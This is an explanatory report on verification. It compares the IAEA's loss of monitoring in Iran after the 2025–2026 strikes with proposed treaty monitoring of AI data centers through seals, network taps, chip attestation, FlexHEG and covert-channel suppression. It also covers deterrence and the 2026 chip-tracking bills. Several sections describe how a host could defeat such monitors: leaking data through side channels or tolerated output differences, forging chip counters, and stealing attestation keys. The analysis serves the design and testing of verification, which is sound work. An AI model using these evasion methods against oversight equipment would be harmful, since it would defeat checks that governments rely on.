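Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States joined in on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June. The agency itself decided on this first interruption, for safety reasons and with Iran's agreement, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

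Iran's refusals came afterwards. On July 2 it enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In September the two agreed in Cairo on steps to resume inspections, but Iran canceled the agreement in November after the IAEA Board passed a resolution urging it to comply fully with safeguards (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

Inspections resumed at undamaged sites. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited each of them at least once, except a power plant in the early stages of construction that had no nuclear material. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that inspectors had not visited any of the bombed sites. The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28. Since then the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power plant, in early June and mid-September.

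#### Seals and cameras

The agency's reports of February and June 2026 do not describe the condition of its seals or cameras at the bombed sites. Inspectors have not been there since before the first attacks, so the agency cannot check directly. Some of the equipment may have survived, but cameras without outside power would have stopped long ago. An intact seal on a container would still be useful evidence if inspectors could reach it, but it would not help them account for a missing container.

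#### Uranium

The IAEA's last full estimate is for June 13, 2025. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) puts the total at 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent. The 60 percent material contained roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. The remaining 8 kilograms is an estimate, so the baseline is slightly uncertain even apart from what happened in the war. At 60 percent enrichment, 8 kilograms contains about a fifth of a significant quantity.

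The agency wrote in June 2026 that it could not provide any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. In July, Grossi told a Russian news agency that his "general impression" was that the material was still at the nuclear sites, according to Xinhua. The two statements are compatible because Grossi was giving an informed impression that the agency had not verified. Satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20 and 60 percent, but they could not show what the vehicles carried.

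As of its most recent report, from November 13, 2026, the agency had not verified the stockpile for 17 months, compared with a target of one month. The report also expresses growing concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. It has no continuity of knowledge to recover at the plant, because inspectors never made a first measurement there.

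#### Iran's reasons

On the first day of the attacks, Iran's foreign minister told the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer of nuclear material out of a monitored site. In February 2026 Iran said normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" under continuing threats, and were inconsistent with its essential security.

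Iran has since attached several conditions to inspections of the bombed sites. In June 2026 a deputy foreign minister said that Iran would discuss inspections only as part of a final agreement with the United States and an end to sanctions. In August its atomic energy chief asked for an approved protocol for inspecting sites in wartime, according to *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. In November Iran said that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was threatening further attacks, and it objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear program, as AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports. Iran says it remains committed to resuming safeguards when conditions allow.

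The security argument has some force, because an accurate list of the uranium's locations would help anyone choosing targets as well as inspectors, and Iran has been bombed twice. But a state that had secretly moved the uranium would have reason to make the same argument, so inspectors cannot infer Iran's motive from the refusal alone. The agency maintains that Iran cannot legally suspend the safeguards agreement or make cooperation conditional on the removal of threats. It has offered to discuss special arrangements for the damaged sites and, in November, suggested that Iran consider gradual technical steps.

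In September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, where Russia and China can veto any action. Twenty-three members voted in favor, and Russia, China and Niger voted against.

#### What inspectors could still recover

If Iran let inspectors in and the uranium containers were intact, much of the uncertainty could disappear within weeks. Inspectors could weigh each container, measure the uranium's enrichment and compare the total with the June 2025 estimate. Because there is so much weapons-usable material, they would probably want to measure every container they could reach.

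Rubble makes this harder because if ten containers were missing, Iran could say that they lay under a collapsed tunnel, and inspectors might need months of digging to check. Some uranium might also have leaked, leaving a real shortage that looked like theft. Even if the uranium matched the records exactly, that would not show how many centrifuges Iran had made since February 2021, and centrifuges in an unknown plant could enrich the remaining uranium to weapons grade.

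### Open breaks and hidden ones

North Korea and Iran removed equipment openly, while war interrupted monitoring in Ukraine and again in Iran. These cases are good evidence that monitoring depends on the host's continued consent and on physical safety. No government relied on secretly defeating a seal, because none needed to, so the cases provide little evidence about whether the seals could withstand a skilled attack.

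An undetected defeat of a seal would not appear in the record. If governments had secretly defeated five seals and the agency had a 20 percent chance of discovering each defeat, there would still be about a 33 percent chance that it had discovered none. We would expect a clean record if nobody had cheated, but it would also be unsurprising if a few governments had cheated skillfully.

Inspectors would get better evidence by measuring some containers whose seals look intact. If 1 percent of 24,000 sealed containers had lost their contents, the sampling formula gives 230 random measurements a 90 percent chance of finding at least one. That would be a reasonable test for widespread defeats. To have the same chance of finding a single emptied container, inspectors would need to measure 21,600, which would remove most of the reason for using seals.

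## Seals and sensors proposed for AI data centers

Several research groups have designed equipment that could check compliance with a future agreement on how governments and companies train or use AI systems. No such agreement is in force, so the evidence on this equipment consists of design studies, simulations and a few early prototypes. Nuclear inspectors who doubt a seal can usually measure the material again, but a finished computation may leave nothing to measure unless someone recorded it.

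### What a monitor would have to show

A large data center holds tens of thousands of AI chips in servers stacked in racks. A group of closely connected racks is called a pod. The same chips can train a model, by adjusting the billions of numbers called its weights, or run a finished model to answer users' requests. An agreement might ban undeclared training or allow data centers to run only approved models.

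According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would need to verify that the host describes its declared computing truthfully and follows the rules, that its known data centers do no undeclared computing, and that it has no hidden data centers. Equipment inside a data center could show which chips are there, that nobody has moved or altered them, and that the declared computing accounts for what they did.

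A data center with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the host can account for 7 million, the remaining 200,000 might have been lost to repairs and idle time, or used by an undeclared job that kept 278 chips busy all month.

Monitoring equipment installed in a known data center cannot reveal a hidden one. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect that following AI chips from the factory onward will work better than searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make the chips.

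### Five kinds of device

| Device | What it can detect | What it could leak | Does it fit existing hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and cameras on racks | Someone removing, adding or opening equipment | The building's layout and staff routines | Yes |
| Tamper-evident enclosures around chips | Someone reaching a chip or its wiring | Little, unless the sensors also pick up the chip's activity | Possibly, but heat and cables must get through |
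| Network taps | Data that does not match the declared computing | Users' messages, model weights and business secrets | Yes on links to the outside, with more difficulty on fast internal links |
| Power and other analog sensors | More computing than the host declared | The rough timing and size of jobs | Yes |
| Attestation built into chips | The wrong software, model or location | Little by design, but a security flaw could expose much more | Only if the chips have secure enough features |

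Seals and cameras need the least new technology. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes linking tamper-evident cameras and entry records to the chips' own electronic proofs of identity. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, suggests that inspectors embed their equipment in clear epoxy with reflective particles. None of these proposals has been tested on working racks.

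Repairs would make sealing servers laborious. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) extrapolates from Meta's records that 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. If a quarter of these required someone to open a sealed server, staff would break about 8,800 seals a year at one site, more than a third as many as the IAEA verifies worldwide. Reusable electronic seals would therefore make more sense than single-use ones.

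An enclosure around a server or chip has to detect drilling and probing as well as an open lid. The radio sensing method of Shaygan Tabar and colleagues is one of the few options with test results, and it still missed some intrusions. AI servers also need powerful cooling, so an enclosure would need openings for air or water. Baker and colleagues list suitable server enclosures among the equipment that engineers still have to design and manufacture.

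A network tap copies the data on a cable. In Cankaya and colleagues' design, it then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the host keeps the data. The inspector can later pick a hash and require the host to produce data that matches it. An optical splitter sends the host a copy of everything the tap transmits, so the host can check that only hashes leave.

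Even hashes can leak information. AI systems produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If each hash covered one token in a standard message, an inspector could calculate hashes for all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialized chip could recover sequences of up to about seven tokens of ordinary language within a month. Calculating each hash over a batch of 100 network packets would prevent this.

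For a data center with 100,000 chips, the host would have to store at most about 1.26 million terabytes a year. The disk drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the data center. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on outside links would initially cost under 0.01 percent of the data center's cost, and taps on internal links about 0.2 to 1.5 percent.

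The team tested the design only in a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. The 100,000-chip data center would send up to 320 gigabits per second, about 8,000 times as much. Commercial taps and experimental traffic filters already handle 100 gigabits per second or more, so speed is probably not the main obstacle. The team had not built a complete device, so nobody has yet tried to defeat one.

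Limiting the speed of a link can also help. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a slow connection to everything else. The slow link could carry text to users, but not the data that thousands of chips must exchange to train a model together.

Analog sensors measure physical effects such as power use, heat and magnetic fields. Baker and colleagues describe two warning signs: chips that use more power than the declared work needs, and declared work that runs unnecessarily slowly. Slow work is a warning sign because a host could run a secret job alongside the declared one and blame inefficient software for the delay. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how fast the declared work should run, which they list as an unsolved problem.

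The sensors should be outside the chip, because the host can falsify readings that pass through its software. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a page on the charitable funding site Manifund, describes a planned test rig with six consumer graphics cards, a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors. It follows an earlier project that used the chips' own readings to distinguish training from other work. The page gives no results for the new rig.

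In attestation, a chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement about itself, such as which software it is running. Some AI chips can already do this. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, existing features can show that the expected model has been loaded and that nobody has altered the code. But outsiders have to trust the manufacturer, and the features give limited protection against physical attack and are typically impractical for the largest models.

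A chip could also help prove its location by responding quickly to a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request must come from no more than 1,000 kilometers away, since the signal travels both ways. But if the host had extracted the chip's key, a different device could reply while the chip was elsewhere.

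Such theft is a realistic concern. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in security features of this type made by Intel and AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair flaws in the hardware itself, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that even Nvidia's high-end H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that a host that controls the server can reset or forge the chip's counters.

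### FlexHEG: a supervising processor for each chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would combine several of these devices. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that monitors an AI chip and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure around the hardware would prevent the host from bypassing the processor or stealing its keys.

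In the most robust version, the processor sits on the chip's data path, perhaps in place of the server's network card. It can then check data as it passes and block work that breaks the rules, even if nobody trusts the AI chip. Processors on many chips could work together to count the operations in a training run and report whether the total was under a limit, without revealing the model. The parties could update the rules only if enough of them approved.

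Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for checking past use. A host that wanted to guarantee its future behavior would need an enclosure that permanently disabled the chip when someone broke in. Otherwise, the host could openly remove the processor once the guarantee became inconvenient.

False alarms are expensive if they automatically disable chips. If each of 100,000 enclosures gave a false alarm once a century on average, the host would lose 1,000 chips a year, worth $30 million at $30,000 each. Baker and colleagues also warn that a rival could misuse a system that can shut down chips, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

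Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimate that building it into all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in advanced AI development. By these estimates, even if manufacturers had started in December 2026, the changeover would come between 2030 and 2034.

Adding a processor to existing servers would be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one such version in less than two years. The added processor could be a card in a spare slot that reads the chip's memory, or a replacement network card. But a host could disconnect a separate part more easily, or falsify the data it receives from the chip, so the enclosure would have to protect the whole server. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures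 power from outside the chip, a much simpler task than checking the data a chip processes.

### A retrofit that relies on guards

In the 2026 working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that any enclosure will soon give full assurance against a capable state, and assumes that rival governments will not trust the same complex chip. The proposed system therefore relies on guards, cameras and inspections to protect the building, with seals and physical unclonable functions as extra protection.

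The system would work as follows:

1. Taps on the cables leaving each pod send hashes of the traffic to the inspector, while the host stores the data.
2. Days or months later, the inspector chooses some of the hashes at random.
3. The host sends the matching data into an isolated room in its own data center, where the host, the inspector and a third party each have a small group of computers.
4. All three groups repeat the computation and check whether it followed the rules.
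5. If they agree, a short result leaves the room, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

The host fails the check if it cannot produce the data. If the computation gives a different answer, the host may have lied about the computation or the equipment may have failed, so someone has to investigate. If the three groups disagree, no result leaves the room. But the inspector's computers could be set up to disagree in order to leak one bit of secret information, so the parties would have to agree on how many disagreements to tolerate.

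Both sides need to inspect only simple parts, such as one-way links and the splitters that copy light from one fiber into two. For everything else, each side relies on its own equipment. The inspector can use a fast commercial chip to repeat the computation without trusting it. A small, simple computer gives the chip the inputs but not the host's claimed answer, so a compromised chip cannot simply return that answer. The computer then compares the chip's answer with the host's.

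As with sealed containers, random checks work best against widespread cheating. If one job in 1,000 breaks the rules, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, however large the data center is. But if the host hides a single forbidden job among a million, the same number of checks has a 0.3 percent chance of finding it. The method therefore suits rules about large amounts of computing better than rules about one dangerous request.

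Repeating a computation exactly is hard because AI chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya proposes that the host record the details that affect rounding, such as the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. A proof-of-concept program reproduced one small language model's calculations exactly, but Cankaya had not optimized it for speed.

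The design could also limit the memory available for secret work. The inspector fills a server's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. Local memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes at least ten times as long. A slow reply would suggest that the host had moved the data elsewhere to free space. Cankaya knew of no demonstration that a probe on the network could measure this difference between servers.

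Cankaya published the draft to invite criticism, and nobody has built the whole system. The draft does not settle how to install and power the taps securely, whether the host can account for all outgoing traffic, or how to tell a technical fault from cheating. Unlike most nuclear monitoring, the system also needs people at the building continuously.

### How much could leak past the taps

The taps can record only the data that passes through them, so a host might run a secret job and send out the results another way, such as by a faint radio signal. MIRI argues that inspectors do not have to block hidden channels completely, as long as they keep the total flow through them to a few kilobits per second.

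One terabyte of model weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 5 kilobits per second, sending it would take

8 × 10¹² ÷ 5,000 = 1.6 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 50 years.

MIRI's own example is a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, which would take more than three years. By then the model would probably be obsolete. But many valuable things are much smaller than a model:

| What someone sends | Size | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
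|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds |
| Page of text | 2,000 bytes | 3 seconds |
| Small add-on that changes how a model behaves | 100 megabytes | 2 days |
| Model weights compressed to a quarter of a terabyte | 250 gigabytes | 13 years |
| Uncompressed model weights | 1 terabyte | 50 years |

The channel could carry about 27,000 pages of text a day. A host that secretly used a banned model to plan a cyberattack would need to send out only the answers. The 50-year figure therefore suggests that smuggling out a large model is impractical, but it gives little assurance against secret use of a model already inside. Cankaya and colleagues recognize this risk and recommend also checking how much computing the chips do.

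The calculation also assumes that 5 kilobits per second is the total for the whole building. If each of 100 pods leaked at that rate, the terabyte would be out in about six months. The calculation does not cover someone carrying out a terabyte drive in a pocket, so the guards have to search people as well as watch the equipment.

Ordinary traffic could be a bigger problem than hidden channels. When inspectors cannot repeat a computation exactly, they have to accept small differences, which the host could use to hide information in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could hide up to 40 megabits per second this way. That is 8,000 times the rate in the 50-year calculation, and enough to send a terabyte in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the host controls every answer, but it explains why the retrofit design depends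 so heavily on exact repetition.

The host worries that the inspector's computers will leak its secrets. These computers handle customers' data and model weights in the isolated room, so Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. That room needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data center, but it might hold as few as three racks.

### Making hidden channels slow

MIRI's defenses use a basic limit from information theory. The maximum rate of a channel, *C*, depends on its range of frequencies, *B*, and the ratio of signal power to noise power, *S*/*N*:

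*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Inspectors can lower a channel's capacity, *C*, by weakening the signal or adding noise. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to 1 kilobit per second, they would have to make the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

MIRI proposes several layers of defense around each group of eight racks. Metal enclosures and electrical filters weaken signals, and noise from generators masks what remains. Sensors monitor for unexpected transmissions, which they can detect despite the noise because the inspectors generate it and can subtract it or briefly turn it off. Inspectors also search for hidden transmitters, sometimes by taking servers apart.

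Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of 10 billion, far more than the example requires. But an enclosure around AI racks needs openings for air, water and thick power cables, and MIRI does not expect it to perform as well. Power cables are especially hard to shield because a filter has to let the electricity through. By MIRI's figures, commercial filters alone could leave hidden channels totaling 640 kilobits to 4.3 megabits per second across a group's 64 power cables. Adding noise should reduce each cable's channel to tens of bits per second.

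The parts would cost roughly $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks worth about $32 million, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of their value. That excludes guards and any racks that inspectors destroy. Dismantling ten racks could cost $40 million. If the host had altered 1 percent of its racks, the inspectors would have only about a 10 percent chance of including an altered one in those ten.

MIRI's analysis is based on three weeks of desk research, and the proposed combination is untested. The physical limit is sound, but leakage depends on how well the enclosures, filters and sensors work together in a building full of hot, noisy machines. MIRI expects governments to want a prototype that specialists have tried to defeat.

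### Testing on working chips

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes plans to test monitoring equipment on two servers, with 16 H100 chips in total, while the servers do ordinary work at a government-funded research institute. The equipment combines attestation, power measurements and network monitoring, and should show where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded.

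Lucid builds the equipment, and the institute decides how to attack it without showing Lucid the test plan in advance. The attacks will include false attestations, false power readings, hidden network routes and physical tampering. Before testing, the two organizations will agree on how to publish the results, including failures. Separating the builder from the attacker avoids the conflict of interest in the Los Alamos seal tests.

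The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid has so far described only plans. It says that the system will not be good enough for a treaty and that nobody has worked out how to expand from two servers to 100,000 chips. One of its targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 percent. An error of 10 percent is less than two chips' worth of work on 16 chips, but if it were consistent, it could hide the work of 10,000 chips in a data center with 100,000.

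Engineers can already build some of the necessary parts for other purposes. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that use strict internal divisions and one-way links to protect AI models from theft by foreign states, and concludes that they can be built now with proven technology. Treaty equipment would also have to resist tampering by the data center's owner.

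## What nuclear monitoring does and does not teach about data centers

Engineers have tested so little of this equipment in real data centers that much of the case for it rests on a comparison with nuclear verification. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, checking AI chips would be no harder than problems governments have already managed. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy plants were, and Washington and Moscow told each other where they based their nuclear weapons, so secrecy about data center locations should not be an insurmountable obstacle. Baker also roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting large data centers would be no higher than that of nuclear inspections.

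Baker also finds that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one. American and Soviet inspectors checked intermediate-range missiles before they checked long-range ones. Governments could start with a limited system for AI and extend it later. But governments greatly strengthened nuclear inspections only after learning that Iraq had nearly built a bomb despite being inspected, so starting small can leave serious gaps until a failure exposes them.

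The argument about secrets is weaker for monitoring inside a data center than outside it. An inspector at a missile base could read a number on a canister without learning how the missile worked, but a network tap sits on a cable that carries users' messages and model weights. Baker's conclusion therefore depends on someone first developing a secure way to check chips without exposing such data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. This is an expert judgment, since nobody has tried it.

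### How a data center differs from a sealed store

| | Sealed nuclear store | AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activity | Containers stay shut for months or years | Staff service the equipment every day |
| What a cheat takes | Material, which leaves a shortage | A copy, which leaves the original in place |
| Check after a gap in monitoring | Measure the material again | Repeat recorded computations, if the host kept the records |
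| Amount that matters | About 8 kilograms of plutonium | An amount of computing that falls as methods improve |
| Life of what inspectors monitor | Often decades | A few years |

A data center resembles an enrichment plant more than a store of nuclear material. Uranium flows through the plant continuously, so inspectors monitor the pipes, much as a network tap would monitor a data center's cables. But any uranium that leaves the plant reduces the amount inside. A host that secretly copies a model still has the original, so an inventory check will not reveal the copy.

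### Testing the lessons

Harack and colleagues expect every verification tool to have weaknesses, so they recommend combining tools that make up for each other's weaknesses. This approach carries over well to data centers if the devices are independent. Two processors from unrelated factories, checking the same data in a network tap, would be much harder to compromise than one. If both came from one factory that the host had infiltrated, the second would add almost no security.

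More devices also raise more false alarms. If 100 pods each had five monitors, and each monitor gave one false alarm a year, inspectors would have to investigate 500 a year.

The practice of planning to measure again after a gap in monitoring carries over least well to data centers. Inspectors can recount the chips, but that shows only that the chips are still there, not what they computed during the gap. That missing record is more like the unknown output of Iran's centrifuge workshops than like plutonium in a can, which inspectors can measure again.

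Inspectors can at least calculate the most computing a host could hide during a gap in monitoring. If the taps fail for three days at a data center with 10,000 chips, the host could have used up to 720,000 chip-hours, as much as 1,000 chips provide in a month. Whether that matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If better methods cut the computing needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds each year, the same 720,000 chip-hours would be three times as large a share of the amount needed a year later.

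An agreement could instead require the host to stop the chips whenever the monitors fail. The host could then do very little unmonitored computing during an outage, as long as independent power sensors confirmed that the chips had stopped. But every monitor failure would interrupt the host's business, and a hostile inspector could cause failures on purpose.

The argument for having attackers test a design early also applies to data centers. Los Alamos researchers found that users rarely fixed a seal once it was in service, and there is no reason to expect data center operators to do better. Cankaya has already invited critics to look for flaws in a draft design.

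Testers of data center monitoring may have an advantage over their nuclear counterparts, because a university can buy the servers that a data center uses but cannot buy a warhead to practice on. A state that wants to cheat can buy the same servers, and Cankaya concedes that it could rehearse in secret on a copy of the whole monitoring system and use only the attacks that worked reliably.

**Devices should be simple.** Both sides accepted New START's neutron detectors partly because the detectors only counted neutrons. A tap on a fast cable cannot be that simple, because it has to hash hundreds of gigabits of data a second. Cankaya proposes using fixed circuits with no reprogrammable software and leaving the interpretation of the data to computers in the isolated room.

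A simple tap that does not parse the traffic cuts it into arbitrary pieces, so one hash may cover the end of one file and the start of another. Inspectors then have to ask for a stretch of traffic long enough to contain whole files. The host could supply a list showing which hashes belong to which file, and inspectors could check the list against the data instead of having to trust it.

Both sides could take apart randomly selected samples of the equipment. This suits cables, optical splitters and simple circuit boards, which cost little and which examiners can understand. It does not suit AI chips, which have tens of billions of transistors too small to check one by one, especially if the manufacturer has put the same hidden function in every chip.

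### Equipment that has to keep up with the chips

The IAEA often takes several years to authorize a device, and even its new passive seal, which has no electronics, took 12 months. Petrie and Aarne's estimates suggest that new AI chips displace older ones in advanced development within about three to four years. If a monitor designed for one type of chip took four years to approve, most of the chips it was meant for would already be doing less important work.

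Designers can reduce this problem by monitoring things that change more slowly, such as doors, power supplies and the cables that leave a building. Cankaya wants equipment that technicians can add to existing data centers within weeks or months, using parts that suppliers already make, at less than 10 percent and ideally less than 1 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware. These requirements rule out waiting for a new generation of chips with built-in monitors. Two rival governments would still need time to examine and approve the equipment, and Russia took 30 days to inspect a comparatively simple neutron detector.

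### Who could make the monitors, and the H20 dispute

The most advanced AI chips come from a few companies, most of them in the United States or closely tied to it. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust the data an American chip reports about itself, and a Chinese host would worry that the chip might also report other information.

That worry became a public dispute in 2025. On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for China to comply with US export rules. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and American experts' claims that tracking and remote shutdown were already practical. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents,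 but did not publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer wrote that the chips also had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. He distinguished hidden hardware controls from optional software that a customer knowingly installs.

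Neither statement settles the matter. The regulator may have had a genuine concern, or it may have wanted to steer Chinese companies toward domestic chips. Nvidia had a commercial reason to deny the claim whether or not it was true, and outsiders cannot easily prove that such a complicated chip has no hidden function. The dispute shows that a host may reject monitoring built into a rival's chip even if the monitoring works as its designers say.

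In Cankaya's design, each side relies on its own processors, so a tap could contain one from each side, both hashing the same data. A mismatch would show that one was faulty or compromised. Hashing requires far less advanced chips than training a model does, so a country that cannot make leading AI chips might still be able to make its half of a tap. Countries with no chip industry would have to rely on someone else's chips.

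### Would the fear of being caught once be enough?

Cankaya argues that monitors do not have to stop every attack. A state that wants to stay in an agreement while secretly breaking it has to avoid detection every time. It will be deterred if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the expected gain from cheating. If being caught would cost a state 20 times what it hoped to gain, a 5 percent chance of detection would be just enough to cancel out the gain.

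Repeated cheating makes detection more likely. With an independent 5 percent chance of detection each month, the host would have a 46 percent chance of being caught within a year and 84 percent within three. The host also has to make the monitors produce false records that will hold up when someone checks them months later, because if it switched the monitors off, the inspector would notice that the hashes had stopped.

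Skeptics can draw a strong reply from the seal studies. The Los Alamos team defeated seals quickly and cheaply, and an attack that works once will probably work again, so the monthly chances of detection are not independent. A host that found a reliable attack might face much the same small risk of being caught after three years as after one month. But a data center would also have guards, power sensors and taps.

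Skeptics can also point out that an alarm may not lead to punishment. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a flaw in the checking software, or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. If other governments acted on only one alarm in ten, the loss from punishment in the example would have to be 200 times the gain instead of 20. Iran's case suggests that even open defiance can bring a slow response, since the IAEA's Board took more than a year to report Iran to the Security Council after Iran suspended cooperation.

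Cankaya accepts that plausible excuses weaken deterrence and that treating every fault as a violation would wreck an agreement. Cankaya therefore proposes learning in testing which faults are common, then agreeing in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends by attributing the problem to error or malice. In a data center, investigators may trace the problem to a failed disk drive but have no way to tell why it failed.

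The parties could avoid some arguments about motive by setting a limit on lost records. Suppose the agreement allowed the host to lose one record in 10,000, and inspectors requested 3,000 at random. An honest host at the limit would fail to produce 0.3 of them on average. A host hiding one job in 100 would fail to produce about 30, which would break the agreement whatever its excuse.

Deterrence seems most likely to work against large violations that continue for months. It is much weaker against a single short violation with a very large benefit, such as copying a rival's model or using a banned one to plan an attack. A government that expected a decisive advantage from one secret training run might also accept a high risk of being caught, especially if punishment would come only after the model was finished.

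### What governments had proposed by December 2026

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, came closest to specifying equipment. It is meant to stop companies from smuggling advanced chips to China, so it concerns where the chips are, not what they compute. Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that he believed smuggling was taking place (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

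The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). This could be software, firmware, hardware, a physical security measure or periodic inventories at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose among these, so the bill does not specify a particular seal, tag or sensor.

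Rehman, who has no legal background, raises several objections that follow from the quoted text:

- The bill does not say that inspections must be random or unannounced, so a customer might have time to hide a shortage.
- Commerce would have a year to require the first mechanisms, compared with 180 days in the original 2025 bill. Stronger ones could take about four years.
- Commerce could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but would not have to. Such a record could later give treaty inspectors a baseline.

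The bill would also require reports to Commerce when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden countries, or when there is evidence of tampering. Owners would first get a reasonable time to check or repair a faulty mechanism. This delay protects honest owners from false accusations, but it could give a smuggler time to move the chips.

Industry has given mixed signals about whether chip tracking is practical. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

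IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia said at the end of November it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of its chips for US government audits. This shows that the company considers some form of location checking workable, but not that the software would resist a customer determined to fool it.

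*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the annual defense bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The bills were not yet law, and the final text was expected within days. Beijing had denounced the bills in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

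Under American export law, unlike a treaty, one government writes the rules and the other gets no right to inspect anything in return. China would therefore have little reason to help the equipment work, and the law might make it more suspicious of similar equipment in a later agreement.

Britain has proposed something closer to an agreement between equals. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

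That day Burnham also read a parliamentary committee part of a letter in which Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) published the exchange. Location tracking could not check a rule about that kind of work, because a company could break the rule without moving its chips out of the building. None of the compact's four themes specifies equipment, and "independent checks" could mean anything from auditors reading a company's test results to taps on its cables.
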